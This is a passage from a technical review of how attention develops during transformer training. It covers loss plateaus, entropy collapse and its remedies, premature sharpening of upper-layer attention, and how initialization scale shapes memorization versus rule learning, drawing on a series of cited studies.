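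The logarithm comes from the random starting weights. A random vector has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt D$ with any given direction, or 0.01 for $D = 10{,}000$. Near the unspecialized state, this alignment grows exponentially, so it takes a time proportional to $\log\sqrt D$ to reach a noticeable size. In a simulation with two heads, ten tokens and $D = 10{,}000$, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the heads began to learn the constant component at about time 1 but did not separate until about time 10.

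The starting weights affect when specialization happens. The time of separation varied between runs, so Sagitova and colleagues had to use the measured initial alignments to match their theory to a particular run. The proof of the second phase assumes small initial weights and a weak average signal, but simulations showed the same two phases outside those limits.

### Focus on frequent tokens

Neither of these models trains token embeddings. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains them in a one-layer transformer with very small initial weights. The data come from a Markov chain that repeats the current token with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a new token from a fixed distribution $\pi$. Under $\pi$, one token is frequent and the rest are about equally rare.

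Their analysis divides training into four stages:

1. **Condensation.** The embeddings and the output matrix grow along a single direction. Each token's embedding becomes a multiple of the same vector, with a length proportional to the token's frequency. The query and key weights stay near their initial size $\varepsilon$ because their gradient vanishes when all weights are zero. The stage lasts for a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and training then approaches a point where the model predicts $\pi$ whatever the current token is.
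2. **Focus.** Near that point, query and key weights reinforce each other and grow exponentially. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j$, so attention shifts toward the frequent token.
3. **Dilution.** The change in attention alters the embeddings in turn. Those of the frequent token and the rare tokens move in opposite directions, which gradually weakens the focus.
4. **New direction.** Small differences in frequency between the rare tokens open up another embedding direction, and the cycle starts again.

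The first two stages follow an order similar to the one in the value-before-score argument, except that embeddings and the output matrix take the place of the values. The analysis also shows that attention can leave the uniform state and then partly return to it. Chen and colleagues derive the stages for gradient flow with unlimited data and long contexts, and report that experiments on WikiText and TinyStories match the predicted cycle.

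### What happens during a loss plateau

If attention can become useful only after the values do, the loss may barely move for a long time and then drop abruptly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied such a delay with a small arithmetic task. The input is 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The model copies the first number, then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. It has one layer and one head and trains with Adam on 256 new sequences per step.

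The model quickly learned to copy the first number, but its loss then plateaued, and during the plateau it tended to repeat the same output token. In the first 50 steps, the repetition rate rose to about 0.8, and token similarity at the output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95. Neither the repetition nor the similarity was present at step 0, so this collapse develops during training. It also occurs in a single layer, whereas the rank collapse in untrained transformers builds up over many layers. The token vectors became alike only after passing through the attention layer.

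Attention began to improve before the loss fell much. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention that went to the positions needed for each sum. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, and much of the early increase came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling.

To test whether attention caused the delay, researchers copied some of the weights from a fully trained model into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from random values. In a separate test, they multiplied the attention at the relevant positions by a constant.

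| Change to training | Loss plateau | Peak token similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | long | about 0.95 |
| Attention at relevant positions multiplied by 10 | shorter | about 0.6 |
| Final query and key weights | no significant plateau | about 0.45 |
| Final query, key, value and output weights | no significant plateau | about 0.15 |
| Final MLP weights | remained | high |
| Final embeddings | remained | high |

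Multiplying the relevant attention by 0.2 or 0.5 instead prolonged the plateau. Together, these tests are good evidence that learning where to attend is the bottleneck in this task. But the runs with final query and key weights also used the final embeddings and the final normalization before attention, because the same query and key matrices would produce different attention with other inputs. These runs therefore show the benefit of a finished attention pattern and don't isolate the effect of the two matrices. The embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't remove the plateau on their own.

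Gopalani and Hu use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, in their main experiments to rule out vanishing softmax gradients as the cause. Without the softmax, the model does not start from strictly uniform attention, but it starts with no preference for the relevant positions. They found similar results with softmax attention, more layers and more heads, and with SGD instead of Adam. They do not explain why the representations collapse or why attention takes so long to learn.

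Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024) had earlier attributed the problem to the softmax in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*. They trained vision transformers on images made of two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits match, the model must classify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. The training labels give only the correct clothing class, so the model has to learn the role of the digits on its own.

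A model that recognizes clothing but chooses between the two pictures at random reaches 40–55% accuracy. The transformers, with seven layers and four heads per layer, stayed at this level for hundreds of epochs. Some then improved abruptly, which Hoffmann and colleagues call a Eureka-moment, while others did not improve within 1,000 epochs. A convolutional network of similar size learned both steps immediately.

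Before the jump, attention went to the wrong tokens and was neither uniform nor concentrated on a single one. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to its current attention weight, so a relevant token with very little attention gets almost no signal to gain more. Raising the learning rate does not solve this, because other parts of the gradient are already large.

The most effective remedy that Hoffmann and colleagues tried was NormSoftmax, an existing method that rescales the scores according to how much they actually vary:

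$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\min(\sigma,\sqrt{d_k})}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the measured standard deviation of the dot products in $QK^\top$. In their model, $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 8. If the dot products have a standard deviation of 2, ordinary attention reduces it to 0.25, while NormSoftmax reduces it only to 1. Another remedy divides by a smaller number at first and increases it to $\sqrt{d_k}$ during training. Hoffmann and colleagues report that their changes to the softmax shortened the delay, made a jump more likely and raised final accuracy. The jump also came earlier when they used the changes in training a model to fill in hidden words on Wikipedia.

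The linear-attention experiments show that a plateau can occur without a softmax, which is compatible with the NormSoftmax finding that a softmax can make one longer. In both studies, the model first learns whatever it can without the right attention pattern.

### How the data affect the delay

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet et al., 2025) examines how the data distribution and repetition affect this process. According to Yüksel and colleagues, it analyzes how a single head escapes uniform attention in the same regression model. The equations above suggest one way repetition can help. If the relevant token occurs $r$ times among $n$ positions, its weight in the uniform average is $r/n$ instead of $1/n$. The values then start to learn $r$ times as fast. The scores of the relevant positions do too, as long as $r$ is much smaller than $n$.

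Repetition in the target also makes a task easier. When Gopalani and Hu trained their model to repeat the first input number at every output position, the loss showed no noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised token similarity to about 0.5. Repetition is easy to learn, which may be why the model also tends to repeat itself on harder tasks. It did so even on a task whose correct outputs never contain the same number twice in a row. Early in training, its outputs used only a few different numbers, and token similarity reached 0.8.

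The number of stages depends on how much the patterns differ in importance. With three equally important groups, Yüksel and colleagues' simplified transformer learned one pattern first and then the other two together, so there were two stages instead of three. Training on a small dataset can also end before attention has developed every pattern the task requires. With 600 training sequences, a model concentrated on the two most important groups and gave little weight to the third.

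### When attention entropy falls in language models

In language models, attention leaves the near-uniform state very early in training. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures this in Pythia-160m, a 12-layer language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. The table gives normalized attention entropy, which is 1 when attention is uniform.

| Training step | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 12 |
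|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

For a query that can see 1,000 tokens, a fall in entropy from 0.95 to 0.54 reduces the number of attended tokens from about 710 to about 40. This change happens between 0.1% and 0.4% of the way through the 143,000 training steps. The first layer's entropy falls later, from 0.98 at step 1,000 to 0.82 by step 4,000. Attention sinks also come later. In the layers Xiang measured, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention up to step 1,000, so the initial fall in entropy does not come from sinks at the first token.

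The change affects how information travels through the model. Xiang ran the model on pairs of different prompts followed by identical text and measured how the difference between their hidden states shrinks with the distance $t$ from the prompt. The difference falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that the prompt's influence fades faster. In layer 11, $\alpha$ rose from 0.41 at step 128 to 0.68 at step 512. In the untrained model, nearly all of the difference remaining far from the prompt had passed through intermediate tokens, each of which averages over everything before it. This indirect route started to weaken as attention became more selective.

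Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *S³*, found a similar time scale in the larger Pythia-1.4B. They ran its checkpoints on ten fixed 1,024-token passages of another model's reasoning about competition mathematics. Attention entropy fell entirely within about the first 2% of training (roughly 2,900 steps), then stayed close to its final level. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) instead reports a sharp early fall followed by a slower decline that continues through pretraining. All three studies found the early fall, but whether entropy then levels off may depend on the model and the text used to measure it. An average over many heads can also stay constant while individual heads continue to change.

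The collapse that Gopalani and Hu found in small models also occurs in language models. They had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters generate eight tokens after each of 100 science questions, then compared the last-layer vectors. Average similarity was 0.4–0.65 at initialization and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 but 0.43 at step 600. These models start with substantial token similarity, unlike the one-layer model, but most of the extreme collapse still develops during training. Some of the similarity may reflect repeated output tokens, although the Pythia results were similar when the models sampled their outputs at random.

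The Pythia measurements are consistent with the order in the simplified models, where the value weights change before the attention scores. Similarity rises within the first few steps, while attention in Pythia-160m is still nearly uniform at step 128, so other weights appear to change the representations first. But the two studies measured different models on different text, and neither tracked when the value weights began to change. The order has therefore been proved in a simplified model, but the evidence from language models only suggests it.

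### How training counteracts clustering

Training can also separate tokens through the feed-forward layers. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, extend the particle model, in which tokens move on a sphere and attention pulls them together. They add a trainable feed-forward layer at every depth and a small amount of random noise. The attention matrix is fixed and the same at all depths. Training minimizes

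$$\ell(\mu_T) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^T \lVert W_t\rVert^2\,dt,$$

where $\mu_T$ is the distribution of tokens at the final depth $T$, $\ell$ is the loss and $W_t$ contains the feed-forward weights at depth $t$. The second term penalizes large weights.

In a deep trained model, the tokens pass through three phases between input and output. Attention first pulls them into a cluster, where they stay through most of the middle layers. Near the end, the feed-forward layers can move them out of the cluster to reduce the loss. The loss depends only on where the tokens end up, so having attention act alone until the last layers reduces the weight penalty.

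Isobe and colleagues prove that if the tokens start in the clustered state, a single step of gradient descent makes them leave it near the final layers. They also prove that, for weights that minimize the training objective, the tokens' distance from the clustered state is exponentially small in the middle layers and can become large only near the first and last layers. They study training between the first step and the optimum only with simulations.

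In this model, tokens separate even though attention never changes, whereas in Gopalani and Hu's experiments they separated as attention became more selective. A full transformer trains both kinds of layer at once, so either mechanism could contribute to the fall in similarity after the early collapse in OLMo-2.

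## What happens when upper layers sharpen too early

The upper layers of a transformer attend to features that the lower layers compute, and early in training those features are still changing. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, argue that the upper layers of GPT-style models settle on sharp attention patterns before these features are stable, and that this makes the final model worse. They call this premature upper-layer attention specialization. Training does not fail, so the harm is visible only in comparison with a better run.

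### Why a wrong match can persist

Suppose a head gives nearly all of a query's attention to an unhelpful token. With $g$ again the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $o$, the score gradient derived earlier for uniform attention becomes

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_m} = a_m\; g\cdot(v_m-o).$$

With 1,000 visible tokens and uniform attention, every attention weight $a_m$ is 0.001. If an unhelpful token holds 99% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, a better token has a weight of about 0.00001, and the gradient that could raise its score is about 100 times weaker than under uniform attention. The gradient that could lower the unhelpful token's score is also weak, because the output already almost equals that token's value. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) derives both effects in a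 study of methods for finding circuits.

Attention reaches this state quickly as scores grow. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) notes that if one score exceeds all the others by $\Delta$, the other $n-1$ tokens together receive at most $(n-1)e^{-\Delta}$ of the attention. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 12, this limit is 0.6%. Adam cannot restore the lost signal for saturated queries, because it rescales each weight's total gradient, and these queries contribute very little to that total.

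*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task designed to cause this problem. A one-layer transformer must find the one vector in a sequence that comes from an unusual distribution, then read out the answer stored with it. In about half of the examples, that vector also lies close to a fixed direction, which is easier to detect. Many models with standard attention learned only this easy cue and reached 50–80% accuracy in training but 20–40% on test data. In these runs, the keys of tokens with the easy cue kept growing longer, which drew more attention to those tokens. Fixing the length of the keys, but not of the queries, gave the correct solution in 58% of runs, the highest overall rate among the methods compared.

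### Slowing the upper queries and keys

To test their account, Zhu and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 270 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At the start of training, they cut the learning rate of the query and key weights in the upper ten layers to a quarter. All other weights followed the normal schedule.

The slowdown ended after three consecutive evaluations in which lower-layer heads gave, on average, at least 0.5% of their attention to the nearest earlier copy of the current token. This happened about 4% of the way through training, and the learning rate returned to normal over the next 1%, so the intervention affected only about the first 240 of 4,770 steps.

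Over three runs, the slowed models had an average final perplexity of 26.30, compared with 26.80 for the control. They reached the control's final loss with 13% fewer tokens, and their average score on seven benchmarks was 0.4 percentage points higher. The gain was smaller in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens with three seeds. Its perplexity fell from 18.23 to 18.10, and the token saving was 8%. Both models were trained on only about ten tokens per parameter, far fewer than current language models, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain after longer training.

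When Zhu and colleagues halved the learning rate for all weights, perplexity rose from 26.8 to 31.4, which suggests that the gain didn't come from correcting a rate that was too high everywhere. They kept the rate halved for the whole run, so the result doesn't show whether briefly slowing every weight would have helped.

### Is early sharpness the cause?

Setting the upper layers' queries and keys to zero makes their attention uniform but leaves their values intact. The resulting rise in perplexity measures how much the model relies on where its upper layers attend.

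| Model | Rise in perplexity at 3% of training | Rise at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 82.3 | 146.1 |
| Upper queries and keys slowed | 0.35 | 17.4 |

The rise at 3% was small largely because slowing had kept the slowed model's upper attention nearly uniform, so making it exactly uniform changed little. The difference at the end is more informative, because by then both models had trained with the same learning rates for about 95% of the run. But heavy reliance on upper attention is not necessarily a defect, since a good model may also need it.

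The timing evidence is weaker than the name "premature" implies. In the control, upper attention crossed the sharpness threshold 3% of the way through training, at the same checkpoint where the lower layers first reached the copying threshold, so the measurements do not clearly show the upper layers going first. Slowing the upper layers delayed their sharpening to 20% of the way through training and left the lower layers' timing unchanged.

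Attention in the upper layers was also far from saturated on average. In the control, its normalized entropy was 0.62 at 3% of training, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 73 of 1,000 visible tokens. If wrong matches became stuck, they did so in particular heads or for particular queries, which would not be visible in an average.

Varying the strength of the slowdown gave these results:

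| Learning rate of upper queries and keys | Upper attention entropy at 3% | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.63 | 26.71 |
| Half | 0.84 | 26.34 |
| Quarter | 0.97 | 26.22 |
| Eighth | 0.98 | 26.23 |

Higher entropy alone does not explain the gain. In a separate run, Zhu and colleagues kept the normal learning rate and added a penalty whenever upper attention entropy fell below 0.80. Entropy at 3% rose to 0.80, but perplexity improved by only 0.06, whereas halving the learning rate produced a similar entropy and improved perplexity by almost 0.4. The speed at which the query and key weights change therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on average sharpness.

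Sharp attention is not harmful in itself. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) raised the learning rate of queries and keys. In a six-layer model for answering questions about a text, a 20-fold increase raised the share of examples with attention concentrated on relevant tokens from 13% to 43%, while the F1 score, a measure of answer accuracy, rose from 56.1 to 56.9. In a one-layer model trained on subject-verb agreement, a 100-fold increase also sharpened attention without reducing accuracy. This second result is compatible with the account of early commitment, because a one-layer model has no lower layers whose features could still be changing.

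### The role of gated feed-forward layers

The same intervention hardly helped a LLaMA-style model of the same size. LLaMA-style models differ from GPT-style ones in several ways. They have no bias terms, they use RMSNorm (a normalization that rescales a vector without subtracting its mean), and their feed-forward layers are gated:

$$\text{GPT-style:}\quad \phi(xW_1)\,W_2, \qquad\qquad \text{gated:}\quad \big(\psi(xW_1)\odot xW_3\big)\,W_2.$$

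The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. SwiGLU and GEGLU are gated layers with different functions $\psi$. Zhu and colleagues changed the components separately and repeated the intervention:

| Model | Perplexity gain from slowing upper queries and keys | Upper attention entropy at 3%, without slowing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-style with RMSNorm | 0.52 | 0.62 |
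| GPT-style without biases | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| GPT-style with SwiGLU | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| GPT-style with GEGLU | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-style with LayerNorm | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-style | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Gating removed most of the benefit, whichever function the gate used. Each row comes from a single pair of runs, and the gains across the three GPT-style pairs had a standard deviation of 0.08, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The LLaMA-style model with LayerNorm also complicates the explanation, because it gained about 12 times as much as the ordinary LLaMA-style model even though its upper attention was no sharper.

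The proposed reason is that gated layers add less to the residual stream early in training. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the scores can grow in one step because of features that are still changing. If those features mainly interact with each other in the scores, the bound is proportional to

$$\eta\,R^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the upper queries and keys and $R$ is the squared size of the changing part of their input. Slowing the upper layers reduces $\eta$, and gating reduces $R$. This is an upper limit on growth and does not prove that the scores grow in harmful directions.

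At initialization, the effect of the gate follows from the starting weights. Relative to a GELU layer, the squared output of a GEGLU layer is

$$\frac{r}{m}\,\nu = \frac{2560}{3840}\times 0.384 \approx 0.256.$$

Here $r$ and $m$ are the hidden widths of the two layers, chosen to give equal parameter counts, and $\nu$ is the variance of the values that enter the nonlinearity. With weights of standard deviation 0.02 and a model width of 960, $\nu$ is $960\times0.0004 = 0.384$. At this variance, the gated output is about half as large as the ungated one because gating multiplies two small numbers. The outputs of gated layers in the upper half were still 52–55% smaller 3% of the way through training. A GELU layer with the gated layer's hidden width of 2,560 had outputs only 22% smaller, so width alone does not explain the difference.

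By the same formula, this initial advantage depends on the initialization scale. If the weights' standard deviation stays at 0.02, $\nu$ grows with width, and the GEGLU layer's output is at least as large as the GELU layer's once the width reaches 3,750. With weight variance $1/d$, the GEGLU layer's output is two thirds the size of the GELU layer's at any width. Gating may therefore protect large models less than the small-model results imply, at least at the very start of training.

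Most current language models use gated layers, so slowing their upper queries and keys would probably improve them little. The finding applies more directly to GPT-2 and Pythia, which have ungated GELU layers and are often used to study how attention develops. It may also explain part of gating's advantage. Replacing GELU with SwiGLU lowered perplexity from 26.74 to 26.21, and slowing the upper queries and keys while keeping GELU lowered it to 26.15.

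### Entropy collapse and unstable training

Early sharpening is a different problem from entropy collapse, in which attention scores grow during training and can make the loss jump or diverge. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) linked low attention entropy to instability in vision, translation and speech models. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

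Researchers tested the link by multiplying the attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, training became unstable. After the same change at epoch 50, training remained stable and the model recovered, but its final accuracy was lower than without the change.

Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

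$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$ and $\gamma$ is a learned number. Of eight training configurations for a vision transformer, seven diverged with the standard design and none with σReparam. Their 32-layer language model did not suffer entropy collapse even without the remedy, and they suspected that the causal mask makes it less likely.

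Later studies did find attention entropy collapse in language models. Hong and Lee, in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, identified the softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the scores as a primary cause. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, studied collapse caused by rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. Even when these errors originated in feed-forward layers, they made the query and key weights grow out of control. All four of their LLaMA-style runs without protection collapsed, compared with none of the four that normalized queries and keys.

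Recent remedies control the scores in three ways:

- **Query-key normalization** prevents large queries and keys from producing large scores. The version in *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small language models, then multiplies the scores by a learned factor.
- **Clipping** shrinks the query and key weights of a head after its largest score passes a threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model with a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens this way without a loss spike, and *Motif 3* (2026) uses the same method.
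- **Adjusted learning rates** limit how fast the scores change. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, make the learning rate of a head's query weights inversely proportional to the size of its key weights, and vice versa.

Anson and Aitchison compared these methods in models based on Qwen3, with about a billion parameters and gated feed-forward layers. Gating did not prevent instability at high learning rates, and at the highest rate clipping did not prevent it either. Normalization worked best with ordinary attention. It seemed impractical for multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token instead of full keys, and there the adjusted learning rates worked best. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, have since made normalization practical there by storing one extra number per token for each group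 of heads. In models with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, normalization gave a lower loss than clipping and raised average benchmark accuracy from 44.8% to 46.3%.

Attention can also keep sharpening without instability. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for predictions from tables, reports that growing attention scales led to sudden jumps in the loss when queries and keys were not normalized. With normalization, the learned factors that multiply the scores kept growing, but the loss stayed nearly constant.

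Methods that cap very large attention scores may do nothing to stop upper layers from sharpening too early. In Zhu and colleagues' control run, scores in the upper layers had an average size of 1.3 at 3% of training, while Anson and Aitchison tested clipping thresholds of 30 and 100. Clipping at those thresholds would not have changed that run unless a few scores were far above the average.

### Learning rates and starting weights

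Zhu and colleagues showed that a brief change early in training can affect the final model, but they changed learning rates rather than starting weights. Smaller initial query and key weights in the upper layers might also delay sharpening. The effect may differ, though, because Adam's steps would stay about the same size and so would change small weights proportionally more.

Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, changed the starting weights in character-level models with 4 to 8 million parameters. In one group of 12 runs, each key matrix began as an exact copy of the query matrix. After 45 epochs, the average alignment between the two was still 0.45, compared with 0.19 in runs where they started independent. The validation losses were nearly equal, at 1.191 and 1.197. The starting relation between queries and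 keys can thus persist through training without clearly affecting how well the model predicts.

Neither result shows which circuits differ at the end. Zeroing the queries and keys of ten layers at once measures how much a model relies on its upper attention patterns together, but it doesn't show which heads formed different mechanisms.

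## Initialization scale and the choice between memorizing and rule learning

Two transformers can fit the same training data equally well but disagree on new inputs, because one has learned a rule and the other has memorized cases. In small models, the initialization scale helps determine whether the model learns the rule or memorizes. In papers on this effect, "reasoning" often refers to rule learning, usually in the narrow sense that the model gives the right output for a combination of familiar operations that never occurred in training, without writing out intermediate steps.

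### A task with two solutions

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that distinguishes memorizing from rule learning. Each input is a sequence of numbers that contains two adjacent anchors, tokens that stand for operations. Anchor 1 means "add 5", anchor 2 "add 1", anchor 3 "subtract 2" and anchor 4 "subtract 8". The model must apply both operations to the key, the number just before the anchors, and ignore all other numbers. For "50, 1, 2", the answer is 56.

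Four anchors form 16 ordered pairs. Fourteen have correct answers in the training data. The pair (3, 4) has a deliberately wrong answer, the key minus 6 instead of minus 10, and the pair (4, 3) never appears. With a key of 50, the two solutions give these answers:

| Anchor pair | Label in training | Model that learned each anchor | Model that memorized each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 46 | 46 | 46 |
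| (4, 4) | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| (3, 4) | 44 (wrong on purpose) | 44 | 44 |
| (4, 3) | none | 40 | 44 |

The first model has learned what anchors 3 and 4 do and treats (3, 4) as an exception. The second ignores the order of the anchors, so it gives (4, 3) the answer it learned for (3, 4). Without the wrong label, both models would output 40.

The second model has learned ten operations, one for each unordered pair, while the first model uses only four operations and one exception. The second model has not memorized every example, since it also handles new keys with familiar pairs.

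### What changes as the starting weights shrink

Zhang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the starting weights to

$$\sigma = d_{\text{in}}^{-\gamma},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the matrix and $\gamma$ is the initialization rate. A larger $\gamma$ means smaller weights. The common default, $\gamma = 0.5$, is LeCun's rule. GPT-2's fixed value of 0.02 corresponds to $\gamma = 0.59$ at width 768 and would correspond to 0.47 at width 4,096.

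The rate strongly affects initial attention. For normalized inputs, the scores have a standard deviation of $d\sigma^2 = d^{\,1-2\gamma}$. At width 768, this gives:

| $\gamma$ | Standard deviation of weights | Standard deviation of attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.136 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Attention therefore starts concentrated on very few tokens at $\gamma = 0.3$ and almost exactly uniform at $\gamma = 0.8$. But $\gamma$ also changes the embeddings and feed-forward layers, so attention alone may not explain the effects of $\gamma$.

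Zhang and colleagues found that models with large starting weights gave the memorized answer for (4, 3) almost every time, while those with small weights gave the rule's answer. Deep models with very large weights failed even on familiar pairs. For each seed, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers. The results therefore show which solutions models can reach at a given scale, which may differ from what a typical run produces. GPT-2 showed the same trend over four runs.

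A follow-up study, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, removed the wrong label and held out both (3, 4) and (4, 3). As $\gamma$ rose, GPT-2 went through four patterns:

1. It memorized individual examples and failed on new ones, even with familiar pairs.
2. It handled familiar pairs but gave different answers for (3, 4) and (4, 3), although the correct answers are the same.
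3. It gave the same answer for both held-out pairs, but the wrong one.
4. It answered both correctly.

With a weight decay of 0.01, $\gamma = 0.2$ led to the first pattern and $\gamma = 0.8$ led to the fourth. The default of $\gamma = 0.5$ fell in between, so learning the rule required smaller initial weights than usual.

The solutions also use attention differently. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the memorizing solution uses the first layer to gather both anchors at the last position. The second layer adds the key, and the final feed-forward layer produces the answer for that combination. In the rule solution, the first layer copies the key to each anchor's position, and the second layer collects the results at the last position. Because the operations are all additions, the model need not apply them strictly in sequence.

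The models' internal vectors support this description. A key of 36 with anchors (3, 3) and a key of 30 with anchors (2, 2) both give 32. In the rule solution, inputs with the same answer produce nearly parallel vectors at the last position, but in the memorizing solution their vectors have little in common. When the 2025 study blocked information from the second anchor, inputs with the same result after the first operation produced similar outputs only in models that had learned the rule.

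### Condensation

As $\gamma$ rises, the trained query weights also cluster into fewer directions. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, define condensation as the tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs. Two ReLU neurons whose input weights point the same way can be replaced by one:

$$a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\, w\cdot x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x) = (\alpha a_1+a_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x), \qquad \alpha>0.$$

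A wide layer with condensed weights therefore behaves like a much narrower one.

A two-layer network with output $\sum_k a_k\tanh(w_k\cdot x)$ shows why small weights have this effect. When the weights are tiny, tanh is nearly linear and the output is close to zero. Under gradient flow on the squared error, every neuron then follows the same equations:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = a_k h, \qquad \frac{da_k}{dt} = w_k\cdot h,$$

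where $h$ is the average of the target times the input. Each $w_k$ grows exponentially along $h$ or $-h$, while the rest of its random starting vector stays small. With large starting weights, a network can fit the data through relatively small changes, so the random directions persist. In a condensed network, the neurons later split into more groups as training fits finer details.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with small weights adds complexity only as needed to fit the data, and that four operations are simpler than ten. In the 2025 study, the stable rank of the query matrix, a measure of how many directions it uses, fell from one pattern to the next. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the number embeddings also formed an ordered arrangement. The evidence is correlational, because $\gamma$ could affect condensation and the solution separately.

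The study also tested ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 999. Its models trained on every problem except those with both numbers between 400 and 600. Models with small initial weights or strong weight decay generally solved these held-out problems correctly. On COGS, a language task that tests new combinations of familiar parts, two settings of initialization scale and weight decay exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar structures. The setting with small weights and strong decay did much better on new structures, but this comparison changed both factors at once.

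### How answer distributions separate rule tokens

*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) explains how small initial weights can favour learning rules over memorizing at the very start of training. Each sequence in the paper's task contains a key from 21 to 120 and two anchors. For anchors 11 to 20, the answer is the sum of the key and both anchors. For anchors 1 to 10, each combination of key and anchors has a fixed, randomly chosen answer that the model can only memorize.

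With $\gamma = 0.3$, a two-layer transformer learned the rule sequences and the random sequences at nearly the same rate and did not improve on held-out rule pairs. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it learned the rule sequences much faster than the random ones and also improved on the held-out pairs.

The explanation concerns the token embeddings. A model with tiny weights gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary a probability of $1/V$. Let $P^s$ be the distribution of correct answers over all sequences that contain token $s$. In a simplified model without attention, the embedding of $s$ initially changes as

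$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} = r_s\left(P^s-\frac1V\mathbf 1\right)W_2^\top W_1^\top,$$

where $r_s$ is the token's frequency and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the network that follows. Two equally frequent tokens with the same answer distribution receive the same update, even if the correct answers depend on which of them is present.

The random anchors all have answers spread evenly from 21 to 120, so their embeddings move together and the model barely distinguishes them. The distribution of answers differs between rule anchors, with an average of 97 for sequences with anchor 11 and 106 for those with anchor 20. Their embeddings therefore separate early, and anchors with similar values stay close together.

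Near-uniform attention supports this process in a transformer because it carries information about the anchors to the last position before any head has learned where to attend.

Yao and colleagues tested the explanation in two further ways:

- **Random answers that depend on the anchors.** They drew the random answers from a range around the key whose width depended on the anchors. The model learned this task faster than the one with fully random answers, although neither has a rule. The narrower range also leaves fewer possible answers, so the answer distributions may not be the only cause.
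- **Natural language.** They trained GPT-2 on a mixture of PrOntoQA, a synthetic set of logic questions with worked-out answers, and TinyStories. The loss fell faster on PrOntoQA, and its tokens had more distinct embeddings early on, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 compared with 0.53 for TinyStories. But PrOntoQA's sentences are also more regular, which could make them easier to learn at any initialization scale.

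The mechanism favours tokens that shift the distribution of answers, but a rule token does not necessarily shift it. For example, in modular addition, where sums wrap around after a maximum, evenly distributed keys give evenly distributed answers regardless of which number the model must add.

### A theorem in which memorization is faster

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that small starting weights slow rule learning but not memorization. Ali's theorem describes a simplified model that receives a key $k$ and two anchors $i$ and $j$:

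$$f = M_{ij}\,e_k + (u_j^\top W_2u_i)\,W_1e_k.$$

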